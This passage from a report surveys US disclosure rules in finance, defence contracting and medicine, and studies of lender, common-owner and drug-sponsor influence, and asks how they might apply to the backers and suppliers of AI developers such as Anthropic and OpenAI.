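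Regulators enforce Item 404. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) gives the example of Lyft, the ride-hailing company. Before Lyft went public, one of its directors helped a shareholder sell about $424 million of Lyft shares to a special purpose vehicle. Lyft did not disclose the director's interest, and in September 2023 it agreed to pay $10 million.

Anthropic published the contracts under Item 601, which requires a company to attach to its filing any contract that is material to it and outside its ordinary business. The company must also attach an ordinary contract if its business substantially depends on it, as with a contract for most of its supplies, or if the other party is a director, an officer or a shareholder named in the filing. This is the finance rule most likely to expose a cloud provider's leverage, because it covers contracts that matter enough to the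 company even if the supplier owns no shares. But the company itself judges how much a contract matters and decides what to black out, although SEC staff may ask to see the full text. Once listed, a company normally has four business days to announce a new material contract outside its ordinary business.

A company that breaks these rules risks an SEC penalty and a shareholder lawsuit for leaving out information. If a prospectus accurately describes a contract that lets a supplier veto every product launch, the SEC has no power to make the company change the contract.

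Some of these rules may soon become looser:

- In May 2026 the SEC proposed sorting companies largely by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) gives the dividing line as $2 billion. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* lists related-party deals among the subjects on which companies would disclose less. By Faegre Drinker (2026)'s account, that part of the change is limited to ending a stricter version of Item 404 that smaller companies now follow.
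- SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the Item 404 threshold or replacing it with a looser test of materiality, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda Signals Possible Shifts in Executive Compensation Disclosure*.
- On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed an overhaul of the rules on executive pay. SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) names Items 403, 404 and 601 among the rules it would amend. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reminds companies that the existing requirements stay in effect for now.

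### The Federal Reserve's test for control of a bank

Bank regulators have more reason than share buyers to care who is behind a company, because a bank's failure can spread. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval before it takes control of a bank. It then comes under the Fed's supervision and is restricted in what other businesses it can run. Owning 25% or more of any class of voting shares always counts as control. Below that level, the Fed can still find that an investor has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

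For decades, investors had to work out what that phrase meant from old decisions and private conversations with Fed staff. A rule that took effect on 30 September 2020 replaced much of this guesswork with a sliding scale. The more votes an investor has, the less business it can do with the bank before the Fed presumes control.

| Investor's voting shares | Business with the investor that triggers the presumption, as a share of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses | Other triggers |
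|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | None | Half of the directors; a contract to manage the bank |
| 5% to 9.99% | 10% or more | A quarter of the directors; contract terms that significantly restrict the bank's decisions |
| 10% to 14.99% | 5% or more | The same, and any dealings that are not on market terms |
| 15% to 24.99% | 2% or more | The same, and any shared officer or employee, or the investor's representative chairing the board |

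Suppose a software company owns 12% of a bank's voting shares, has one of the nine board seats, and sells the bank services that make up 6% of the bank's yearly expenses. The Fed would not presume control based on the shares and board seat alone, but it would here because the contract exceeds 5% of the bank's expenses. The company could cut the contract to 4% of expenses, sell shares until it held less than 10%, or argue in a hearing that it has no controlling influence over the bank.

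An investor with a third or more of a bank's total equity triggers the presumption however few votes it has, and the Fed can count debt that works like equity. The Fed also treats most stock that a holder could convert into voting shares as already converted, except for some stock that gains votes only when sold to others.

The investor files no regular public report under this test, but it must get approval before it acquires control. In practice, many investors check their plans with the Fed first, so the Fed learns about the contract while the parties can still change it. Breaking the act can cost up to $25,000 a day before inflation adjustments, and the Fed can order an investor to give up its control.

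### The register of company owners

Finance also briefly had a rule aimed at the layers of legal entities that hide investors. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small American companies to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, who owned or controlled them. From January 2024, a company had to report the name, birth date, address and identity document of everyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25%. FinCEN counted non-voting ownership interests too.

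The register was never open to the public. Law enforcement and security agencies could use it, and so could a bank if its customer consented. Wilful failure to report carried a civil penalty of up to $500 a day before inflation adjustments, and up to two years in prison. The 23 exemptions included one for companies with more than 20 full-time US staff and over $5 million in sales, and another for many professionally managed funds. The act would therefore have exempted a large developer but covered some of the vehicles that buy its shares.

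On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against American citizens or companies. An interim rule later that month limited the duty to companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state, and even these can leave out their American owners. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to report under the original rule and roughly 12,000 under the new one. A Delaware vehicle no longer has to report its owners, even if all of its money comes from abroad, and neither does a Cayman Islands vehicle that buys shares without registering in any state.

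### Foreign influence over defence contractors

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can work on classified contracts. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the government must examine whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power can come from shares, a contract or something else, and officials can act without showing that the foreign interest has used it.

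The company answers ten questions on Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, and has to explain each yes. The questions cover:

- foreign holdings of 5% or more in any class of the company's shares, with or without votes;
- voting shares held in names that conceal the beneficial owner, if they come to 10% or more of a class;
- foreign citizens on the board or in senior management, and directors or managers who also work for foreign organisations;
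- any foreign power to choose directors or direct the company's other decisions;
- contracts, agreements and understandings with foreign persons;
- debts and other obligations to foreign persons;
- income, if a single foreign source provides 5% of revenue or profit, or all foreign sources together provide 30%;
- the company's own stakes of 10% or more in foreign organisations;
- anything else that could let a foreign person influence the company.

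Most of the questions about contracts and debts have no minimum amount. The answers go to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does not publish them. A company must also report later changes and tell the agency when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer. Lying on the form is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

The agency does not automatically refuse a company that answers yes. It negotiates a remedy based on the country involved, the sensitivity of the work and the size of the foreign interest. If a foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution is usually enough. In it, the directors acknowledge the holding and commit the company to keeping classified information from the shareholder. If the shareholder can appoint a director but does not control the company, the remedy is normally a security control agreement. This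 lets the appointee sit on the board but adds agency-approved American directors and a board security committee.

A company controlled by a foreign parent needs a stronger arrangement. Under a special security agreement, the parent has representatives on the board, but independent American directors outnumber them. The company may also need a separate decision that the national interest justifies its access to the most sensitive material. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the parent hands its votes to American citizens with security clearances, who run the company much as if it had no foreign owner. The parent keeps its profits and a say in a few matters such as selling, merging or dissolving the company. Like Anthropic's non-voting stock, this separates the right to profits from the right to control, but a government official approves the people who hold the votes.

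When the influence comes from money rather than shares, officials can ask the company to change or end a loan agreement, pay off a problem debt, find other sources of income, or show that it could survive without the foreign backer. A company that refuses can lose its clearance, and with it the ability to win classified work. No finance rule outside banking gives officials comparable power over a supplier contract.

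The main limit of the defence disclosure rules, when applied to an AI developer's backers, is that they cover only foreign interests. Amazon could hold most of a contractor's debt and supply all its computing, and the contractor could still answer no to every question on the disclosure form.

### Other checks on defence contractors and foreign investors

Checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) used to apply only to companies with access to classified work. Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 required the Pentagon to extend them to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, including unclassified ones. Contractors would disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign influence before an award, and keep the information current during the contract. Purchases of commercial products and services, which might include much AI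 software, are exempt unless a senior official decides that a particular purchase is risky. The Pentagon set out its internal procedure in May 2024, but companies do not have to make these disclosures until it adds new clauses to its contracts.

A separate set of rules, long found in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, covers conflicts of interest among contractors of any nationality. The rules apply when a contractor's other business could bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. The standard example is a company that writes the specification for a system and then bids to build it. The rules have no dollar threshold. The contracting officer looks for conflicts before awarding the contract and can ask bidders to disclose relevant interests. The officer can then refuse the award, bar the company from later contracts, or require a safeguard such as separating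 two teams inside the company. A senior official can waive the rules if that serves the government.

Foreign investors also face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2020 it can also review non-controlling stakes of any size in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor access to private technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions about the technology. A limited partner who gets none of these is usually not subject to review.

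Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, though it can also review deals that were not filed. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the deal involves critical technology that would need an export licence to reach the investor, or if an investor at least 49% owned by a foreign government is buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. Since December 2024, the penalty for failing to make a mandatory filing has been up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

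CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, such as barring the investor from certain sites or data. If conditions are not enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell, even years later if CFIUS never cleared the deal. The committee keeps filings confidential, so the public often learns of a case only if one of the companies discloses it.

### Payments to doctors

The best-known US rule on disclosing commercial ties in medicine is the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, which responds to a long-standing concern that such ties affect professional judgement. Makers of drugs, medical devices and medical supplies must report what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals and, for payments since 2021, groups such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They report to the federal agency that runs Medicare, which publishes the data each summer in a searchable database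 called Open Payments.

The reporting threshold is low and rises with inflation. For 2026, a company need not report a payment of less than $13.82 unless its payments to that person total more than $138.13 over the year, in which case it must report them all. Meals, consulting fees, travel, research funding and royalties all count. So do shares in the company owned by a doctor or a doctor's close relative, unless they trade on the stock market.

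Each entry gives the doctor's name, the company, the amount and the type of payment, and many also name the product involved. Doctors get at least 45 days to check their entries and dispute mistakes before publication. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $10,000 for each payment it left out, or up to $100,000 if it did so knowingly. The yearly caps on these fines are $150,000 and $1 million respectively, before inflation adjustments.

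The act doesn't forbid any payments or require anyone to approve them. Patients, journalists and employers can look up a doctor's payments and draw their own conclusions, and researchers can compare payments with prescriptions. Companies may wait up to four years to publish payments for research on new products, so that competitors don't learn what they are working on. Developers worried about exposing commercial plans could cite this delay as a precedent.

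### Interests of the people who test drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug or device can go on sale, and its decision depends heavily on trials that the manufacturer pays for. Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company that applies for approval has to list the investigators who ran the important trials. For each one it must certify that there were no financial interests of certain kinds, or else disclose them and explain what it did to limit bias. The interests are:

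- pay that depends on the result of the trial;
- a patent or other property right in the product;
- shares or options in the sponsor, at any value if the sponsor is not listed, and above $50,000 if it is;
- other payments from the sponsor above $25,000, not counting the cost of the trial.

The FDA's disclosure rule also covers the investigator's spouse and dependent children, and it applies to shares and other payments until a year after the trial ends. The dollar figures date from 1998, and the FDA has not raised them with inflation.

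The requirement to disclose pay that depends on a trial's result is especially relevant to milestone funding. A sponsor that paid a trial doctor a bonus for a favourable result would have to tell the FDA, however small the bonus. The regulation does not prohibit the bonus, but the FDA can audit the doctor's data, ask for a new analysis of how far the result depends on that doctor, ask for another independent study, or refuse to rely on the trial. It can also refuse to consider an application that lacks the financial information.

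This arrangement keeps the doctor's contract separate from the FDA's decision about the drug. If the agency seriously doubts the data, the company seeking approval has to remove that doubt, even if the agency can't prove that the money changed the result.

### Journals and trial registries

Medical journals have no legal power to require disclosure, but researchers need to publish in them. Journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ask each author to declare all support for the article, with no time limit, and other relevant relationships over the previous 36 months. The committee's form sets no minimum amount for what must be declared. The journal publishes the declarations with the article. If an author leaves something out, the journal can print a correction, tell the author's employer or, in serious cases, retract the article.

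Journals also expect authors to describe what the sponsor did, which few of the other rules cover. Authors state whether the sponsor took part in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, writing the article or deciding to publish it. An editor can refuse an article if the sponsor could have stopped its publication. However, the journal relies on the authors' own account and can rarely check it.

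Trial registries make it harder for sponsors to hide unfavourable studies. In 2005 the leading journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 federal law then required registration for most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest stage. Under 42 CFR Part 11, the sponsor or lead investigator must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must normally post the results, good or bad, within a year of collecting the main data, but can delay this if the product is not yet approved. The penalty can reach $10,000 a day before inflation adjustments, and a federally funded researcher can lose grant money.

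A clinical trial's registry entry names the sponsor and its collaborators and records the main outcome the trial will measure, so readers can see whether it later changed. When results are posted, the entry must also disclose whether an agreement lets the sponsor restrict what an outside lead investigator says or publishes about them. The registry therefore makes public one important term of a private contract but not the contract itself, which avoids much of the argument over trade secrets.

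### Who receives the information, and what they can do

The table sets the rules side by side, with penalties before inflation adjustments.

| Rule | Who reports, and when | Who receives it | Penalty for not reporting | What can follow a truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules 13D and 13G | Investors with over 5% of a class of voting shares | SEC and the public | SEC penalties; temporary loss of votes for a late switch to 13D | Investors trade or vote |
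| Item 404 | Listed companies, for insider deals above $120,000 | SEC and the public | SEC penalties and shareholder lawsuits | Investors trade, vote or object |
| Item 601 | Listed companies, for material contracts | SEC and the public, with some terms blacked out | The same | The same |
| Federal Reserve control test | Investors, before they gain control of a bank | The Fed | Up to $25,000 a day | The Fed refuses, or the investor cuts its stake or business ties |
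| Corporate Transparency Act | Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered in a US state, for 25% owners and people with substantial control | Treasury; not public | Up to $500 a day, and prison | Investigators follow up |
| FOCI and Standard Form 328 | Companies with, or seeking, a facility clearance | Defence officials; not public | Loss of clearance; up to five years in prison for lying | Changes to the board, votes, loans or contracts |
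| Section 847 | Defence contractors above $5 million, once contract clauses apply | Pentagon | Possible loss of the contract | Conditions on the contract |
| Contractor conflicts of interest | Bidders, when officials ask; no minimum | Contracting officer | Possible loss of the contract | Safeguards, exclusion or a waiver |
| CFIUS | Foreign investors in sensitive businesses; some must file | CFIUS; not public | Up to $5 million or the deal's value | Conditions, a block or a forced sale |
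| Open Payments | Drug and device makers, from $13.82 a payment or $138.13 a year | Medicare agency, then the public | Up to $100,000 a payment if knowing | Patients, employers and researchers decide |
| 21 CFR Part 54 | Companies seeking FDA approval, for shares above $50,000, payments above $25,000 and any success pay | FDA | FDA can refuse the application | Audit, new analysis, new study or rejection of the data |
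| Journal declarations | Authors; no minimum | Editors, then readers | Correction or retraction | Editors refuse the article; readers discount it |
| Trial registration | Sponsors or lead investigators, within 21 days of the first patient | The public | Up to $10,000 a day; loss of grants | Readers compare the plan with the results |

The three fields differ mainly in who is supposed to act on a disclosure. Financial disclosure rules mostly inform investors and leave them to sell, vote or sue. The rules therefore omit whatever would not affect the share price, and the ownership rules omit stock that carries no vote. Banking is the exception, because the Fed has to approve an investor's control of a bank and can demand that an investor reduce its business with the bank.

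Defence contractors disclose their debts, contracts and non-voting stock to an official who can require changes. The public sees almost none of this and has to trust that the official has asked for enough. Medicine has separate disclosures for the public and for a regulator. Open Payments gives the public a long list of small payments and leaves readers to judge them, while the FDA gets a shorter list about the people whose work it is about to rely on.

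Few rules in the three fields require anyone to report a backer's requests. An investor that presses managers hard enough to have to file a Schedule 13D must state its purpose, and a journal author must describe the funder's role in the study. The other rules cover stakes, debts, payments and contract terms.

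## Studies from other industries of funder influence and of disclosure

Disclosure rules in finance, defence contracting and medicine rest on the assumptions that backers sway decisions and that disclosure does some good. Economists and medical researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with data on loans, air fares and drugs. The better studies try to estimate what a company would have done without its backer, which contracts and leaked messages cannot show.

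### When a borrower breaks a loan condition

Corporate loans usually come with conditions called covenants. A borrower might have to keep its net worth above $1 billion, for example, or hold enough short-term assets to cover its short-term debts. If it breaks a covenant, the lender can demand the whole loan back, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Lenders almost always waive the breach instead, but ask for something in return.

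Companies that break covenants tend to be in trouble, and troubled companies cut spending whether or not a lender asks them to. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) therefore uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below the covenant's threshold. If the covenant requires $1 billion, a company worth $1.05 billion is in much the same state as one worth $0.95 billion, but only the second company's lender can call in the loan. A sudden change in behaviour at the threshold is therefore probably due to the lender.

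The data covered loans from 1994 to 2005 and included 499 American companies with a covenant on short-term assets and 1,100 with one on net worth. About a third of the companies broke their covenant at some point. After a breach, spending on buildings and equipment fell by about 1% of the company's capital per quarter, a drop of 13%. The drop is much larger in a simple before-and-after comparison. Among companies with the covenant on short-term assets, investment fell from 8.6% of capital a quarter to 5.1%, but most of that drop probably came from the companies' own difficulties.

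After breaking a covenant, some borrowers cut investment far more than others. Investment fell by 2.3% of capital at companies with a single lender, compared with 0.3% at those that had borrowed from a large group of banks. It fell by 1.7% at companies new to their lender and by 0.2% at long-standing customers. Companies with a lot of cash cut investment more than companies with little (2.1% against 0.2%), which doesn't fit well with the theory that backers have most power over companies short of money. Chava and Roberts think lenders were stopping managers from wasting the spare cash. The comparison includes only companies that had already broken a covenant, so cash may help a company avoid a breach even if it doesn't protect the company afterwards.

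Lenders also seem to affect who runs the company. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, searched the SEC filings of all American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008 and found that 10% to 20% reported a broken financial covenant in any given year. Their 2009 working paper used a sample of 8,945 companies with 4,412 new breaches. Among those in the S&P 1500, an index of larger listed firms, boards forced out about 1.5% of chief executives per quarter in the year before a breach, about 3% in the quarter of the breach and nearly 4% in the next. Most companies that broke a covenant were far from bankruptcy, and 23% of companies in the sample with over $5 billion in assets broke one at some point.

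The evidence that lenders influence the dismissal of chief executives is weaker than the evidence that they influence investment. Nini and colleagues controlled for falling profits and share prices, and point out that dismissals clustered right after the breach although performance had been declining for a year. But a board might also dismiss a chief executive because the breach was embarrassing, without hearing from the bank. US law can hold lenders liable for interfering directly in a borrower's management, so they have reason to present their views as advice while the borrower waits for its waiver. The doughnut chain Krispy Kreme replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as part of its concessions after a breach.

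One of their examples shows how little of this reaches a casual reader. In 2005 Digital Generation Systems told investors that its lenders had waived a breach, cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and made "certain other changes". Investors had to read the amended contract attached to the filing to learn that those changes included a higher interest rate, tighter limits on dividends and a cap on capital spending half as high as before.

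Neither team treats lenders' intervention as bad in itself. Chava and Roberts warn that when investment falls, the lender may have stopped either a wasteful project or a good one. Nini and colleagues found that share prices did about 5% a year better than expected in the months after a breach, so shareholders seem to have gained from the lenders' involvement. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, found that borrowers rarely switched lenders after a breach, even though the existing lender offered worse terms. They also found that lenders had the greatest effect on borrowing where other sources of money were expensive.

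### Investors that own shares in competing airlines

Investment firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in most large listed companies, including airlines that fly the same routes. If one airline cuts its fares to win passengers from another, an investor with equal stakes in both can end up worse off because average fares fall, so it would prefer the airlines to compete less. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) tested whether airlines behave in line with this preference.

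They measured common ownership on each route by adding up, over every pair of airlines j and k:

sⱼ × sₖ × λⱼₖ

Here s is an airline's share of the passengers, and λ is the weight that airline j's managers give to airline k's profits because the two share owners. Azar and colleagues calculated λ from shareholdings and votes. If three airlines each carry a third of the passengers and every λ is 0.3, the six pairs (counting each in both directions) add up to 0.2.

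A 2017 version of the paper estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. Azar and colleagues don't claim that this correlation proves cause and effect. BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival, Barclays Global Investors, provided a better test. The deal increased common ownership on some routes more than others, and airline shares were too small a part of either firm's portfolio for expected fares to have motivated it. That test implied that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%, and that the deal alone raised the average fare by about half a percent.

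Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the measure's link to fares did not come from its ownership part. An airline's share of a route can change for many reasons that also affect fares, so they repeated the analysis with dummy values for one part of the measure at a time. The link survived with real market shares and dummy ownership, but disappeared with real ownership and dummy market shares. They also noted that at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and that the link weakened a lot if shareholders lost their control, or their claim on profits, during a bankruptcy.

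*A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”* (2022), the original team's reply, argued that the dummy market shares were faulty. When an airline left a route, the critics set its market share to zero and left the others unchanged. In the example of three equal airlines, the measure would then fall from 0.2 to about 0.07 even though ownership had not changed. The critics' test therefore reacted to the number of airlines as well as to ownership. After the team corrected this, changes in ownership alone were associated with higher fares. Tecu (2021) noted in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership at Seven Years* that the result became stronger when the team dropped the bankruptcy periods altogether.

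The reply deals well with the critics' main test, but how much control a fund has over an airline is harder to settle from fares. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) suggests that the kind of investor matters. Joint holdings by the three biggest asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) were associated with lower fares, though not in every version of the analysis, while joint holdings by other shareholders were associated with higher ones. Azar and Vives argue that a fund which owns a piece of nearly every company benefits when cheap flights help the rest of its portfolio.

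Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If common owners soften competition, the two developers may race each other a little less, which could leave more time for testing. Tecu notes that an owner doesn't have to ask for this, and can simply push the companies less hard than an investor with a stake in only one of them would. But the three investors also earn money when developers use more computing, which may give them a reason to want the race to continue.

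### Venture funds with competing drug start-ups

Venture funds are more like AI developers' backers than asset managers are, because they hold large stakes in young companies and decide whether to fund the next stage of development. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied venture funds that had backed two start-ups working on similar drugs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the study covered 1,045 early-stage drug projects at 481 start-ups, and 39% of the start-ups shared a venture investor with a close competitor.

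The researchers looked at what happened to a start-up after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two shared an investor, the start-up that had fallen behind was less likely to advance its own project and less likely to receive more venture money. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of NEA, a venture firm that had invested in two start-ups testing obesity drugs, Intarcia and Rhythm. Rhythm's drug reached the next phase of trials by December 2012. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Other investors often did not step in when a shared investor left.

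This design supports a causal reading fairly well, since the lagging start-up doesn't control when its competitor succeeds. Its weakness is that funds choose their start-ups. A fund may pick pairs with unusually similar drugs, and any sensible investor might drop the weaker of two near-identical projects. Taylor and colleagues found larger effects where the fund owned more of the start-up, which fits an explanation based on control. They also found that drug categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture money, but they do not claim that the ownership caused this.

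According to an earlier abstract by Li, Liu and Taylor, sharing a venture fund with a competitor harms competition only in limited circumstances, such as markets with few competitors and funds with large stakes. Leccese, who also studied start-ups with a shared fund, found that those the fund backed after investing in the same line of business raised more money than start-ups without a shared investor. Those it had backed earlier tended to lose out, unless both investments came in the same year.

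The worrying case for an AI developer is a safety delay that lets a competitor get ahead. A backer with money in both companies might then put its next billion into the leader, as NEA did. This would be an ordinary investment decision, requiring no opinion about the safety tests.

### Who pays for a drug trial

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether funders affect what researchers report. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, combined 75 papers that compared trials paid for by drug and device makers with other trials. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

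In a Cochrane review, company-funded medical trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Cochrane rates the quality of that evidence as low. The review included only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether funding made a difference.

Company trials did as well as independent trials on most standard checks of their methods and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which drug), so careless methods do not explain the gap. However, the conclusions of company trials matched their results less often.

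Cochrane concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, but its comparison can't prove that, because companies choose which trials to pay for and may mostly choose drugs that already look promising. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed much of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its maker had paid for the trial. In an example ScienceBlog gives from the 509 published trials Oostrom started with, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

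Three trials is a very small sample, and a sponsor still decides details such as doses and the type of patient. But the comparison covers the same drugs, so the quality of a company's product can't explain the difference. Observable features of the trials did not explain it either. Publication bias, the tendency of unfavourable trials to stay unpublished, explained an important part of it.

The gap persists in newer research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works, so these percentages are a poor guide to trials in general. The difference between the two groups is more informative, though companies may again have funded the trials of their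 most promising products without outside partners.

Most reports of clinical trials state who paid for them, which is how these researchers could sort the trials by funder. Readers could see the funder's name too, yet the gap in results has persisted.

### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on what happens when an adviser has to disclose a conflict of interest. An estimator saw a jar of coins for a few seconds from a distance and guessed how much money was in it. An adviser, who could examine the jar closely and knew the range in which its value lay, wrote down a suggested figure for the estimator. Estimators earned more for guesses closer to the truth.

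The researchers assigned people at random to three versions of the game:

- The adviser earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate.
- The adviser earned more when the guess was too high, and the estimator did not know this.
- The adviser earned more when the guess was too high, and the estimator knew.

Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators' own guesses averaged roughly $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, but it also raised the advice by about $4, and their guesses still rose by about $1. Estimators therefore did worse when the conflict was disclosed, while advisers did better.

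Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other side to discount the advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions of the game, the experiment gives strong evidence that disclosure caused the change in this game. It is less clear how far this applies to people who meet more than once, have reputations to protect or can ask for a second opinion.

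The same three researchers found a similar effect in 2011 with estimates of house prices, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Disclosure worked better in experiments with different rules. Church and Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when the people who received the advice could also punish the adviser, at a cost to themselves. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could turn down the conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and gave less biased advice.

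A field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic suggests that real patients may barely react to learning about their doctors' payments from industry. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) arranged for some patients to receive this information before an appointment. These patients knew more about the payments than other patients did, but they trusted their doctors about as much and were as likely to keep the appointment.

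### Payments to doctors and what they prescribe

The Open Payments database let researchers compare companies' payments to doctors with prescriptions across the United States. DeJong and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for nearly 280,000 doctors who treated patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Doctors who had accepted even one meal from the maker of a drug, usually worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had not. This can't show that the meals caused the difference, because sales staff have good reason to invite doctors who already like their product.

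Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) followed the same doctors over time. Before receiving a payment from a drug company, doctors showed the same prescribing trend as doctors who were not about to be paid. In the months just afterwards, they prescribed more of the company's drug. That timing makes a causal effect much more likely, although a company might still time its payments to a doctor's growing interest in its drug. The drugs they moved towards were slightly less effective, but the difference was too small to matter much to patients.

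Neither study tests whether publishing the payments changes anything. The best natural experiment on that question comes from Massachusetts, which passed its own disclosure law in 2008, before the federal database existed. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compares doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it, in states without such a law. After the law took effect, Massachusetts doctors prescribed less than their neighbours in all three types of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. Guo and colleagues think this was mostly because doctors watched their own behaviour more carefully, since patients rarely look up such records.

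Comparing neighbours on both sides of a border rules out many other explanations, such as national news about a drug. But the same Massachusetts law also restricted some gifts, so publication may not explain the whole effect. The study also doesn't show whether patients were better off, since a doctor who becomes wary of industry might prescribe too little.

In 2021 the same researchers studied the national rollout by comparing states that already had disclosure laws with states that did not. Payments fell by only about 2% on average after disclosure, and they rose significantly for 14% of drug-doctor pairs. The fall was smaller among doctors who had been receiving the most, so disclosure seems to have had the least effect on the payments that would most concern a regulator.

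### Heart trials before and after registration

A different kind of disclosure requires researchers to say in advance what they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a government agency, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers were registering that outcome publicly in advance, only two (8%) did.

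Before registration, a team that found no effect on heart attacks could look through its data for something that had improved, such as blood pressure or hospital stays, and present that as the purpose of the trial. Kaplan and Irvin found that nearly half of the later trials reported a benefit on some other measure of heart health, so without registration those trials might have been presented as successes.

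The design does not support a firm causal claim, because every trial moved from one system to the other at about the same time, with no comparison group. Ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit, and researchers may have already tested the best ideas. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither company co-funding nor the use of placebos accounted for the change. Oostrom's finding that registration may reduce sponsor bias comes from a different set of trials and is also consistent with registration having an effect.

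A public agency with no product to sell funded the heart trials, so the older results were probably too positive because researchers like to report success. Registration made disappointing results harder to hide, whoever had paid for the trial.

### What carries over to AI developers

The loan studies apply most directly to AI developers, which also borrow. American companies break loan conditions often enough that the penalty rate in Broadcom's notes to Anthropic matters in practice. But a bank that wants its money back has a clear reason to make a borrower cut spending on buildings, and researchers can see the cut in the next quarterly report. If a supplier pressed a developer to shorten its testing, the accounts would not show it.

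Drug trials also make funder influence easier to study because both sides of Oostrom's comparison measured the same thing, patients' improvement on a standard scale. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may have a similarly measurable result, which a sponsor could bias in similar ways. A decision to release the model has no such measure, because a careful company and a reckless one could reasonably disagree about whether to launch after seeing the same test result.

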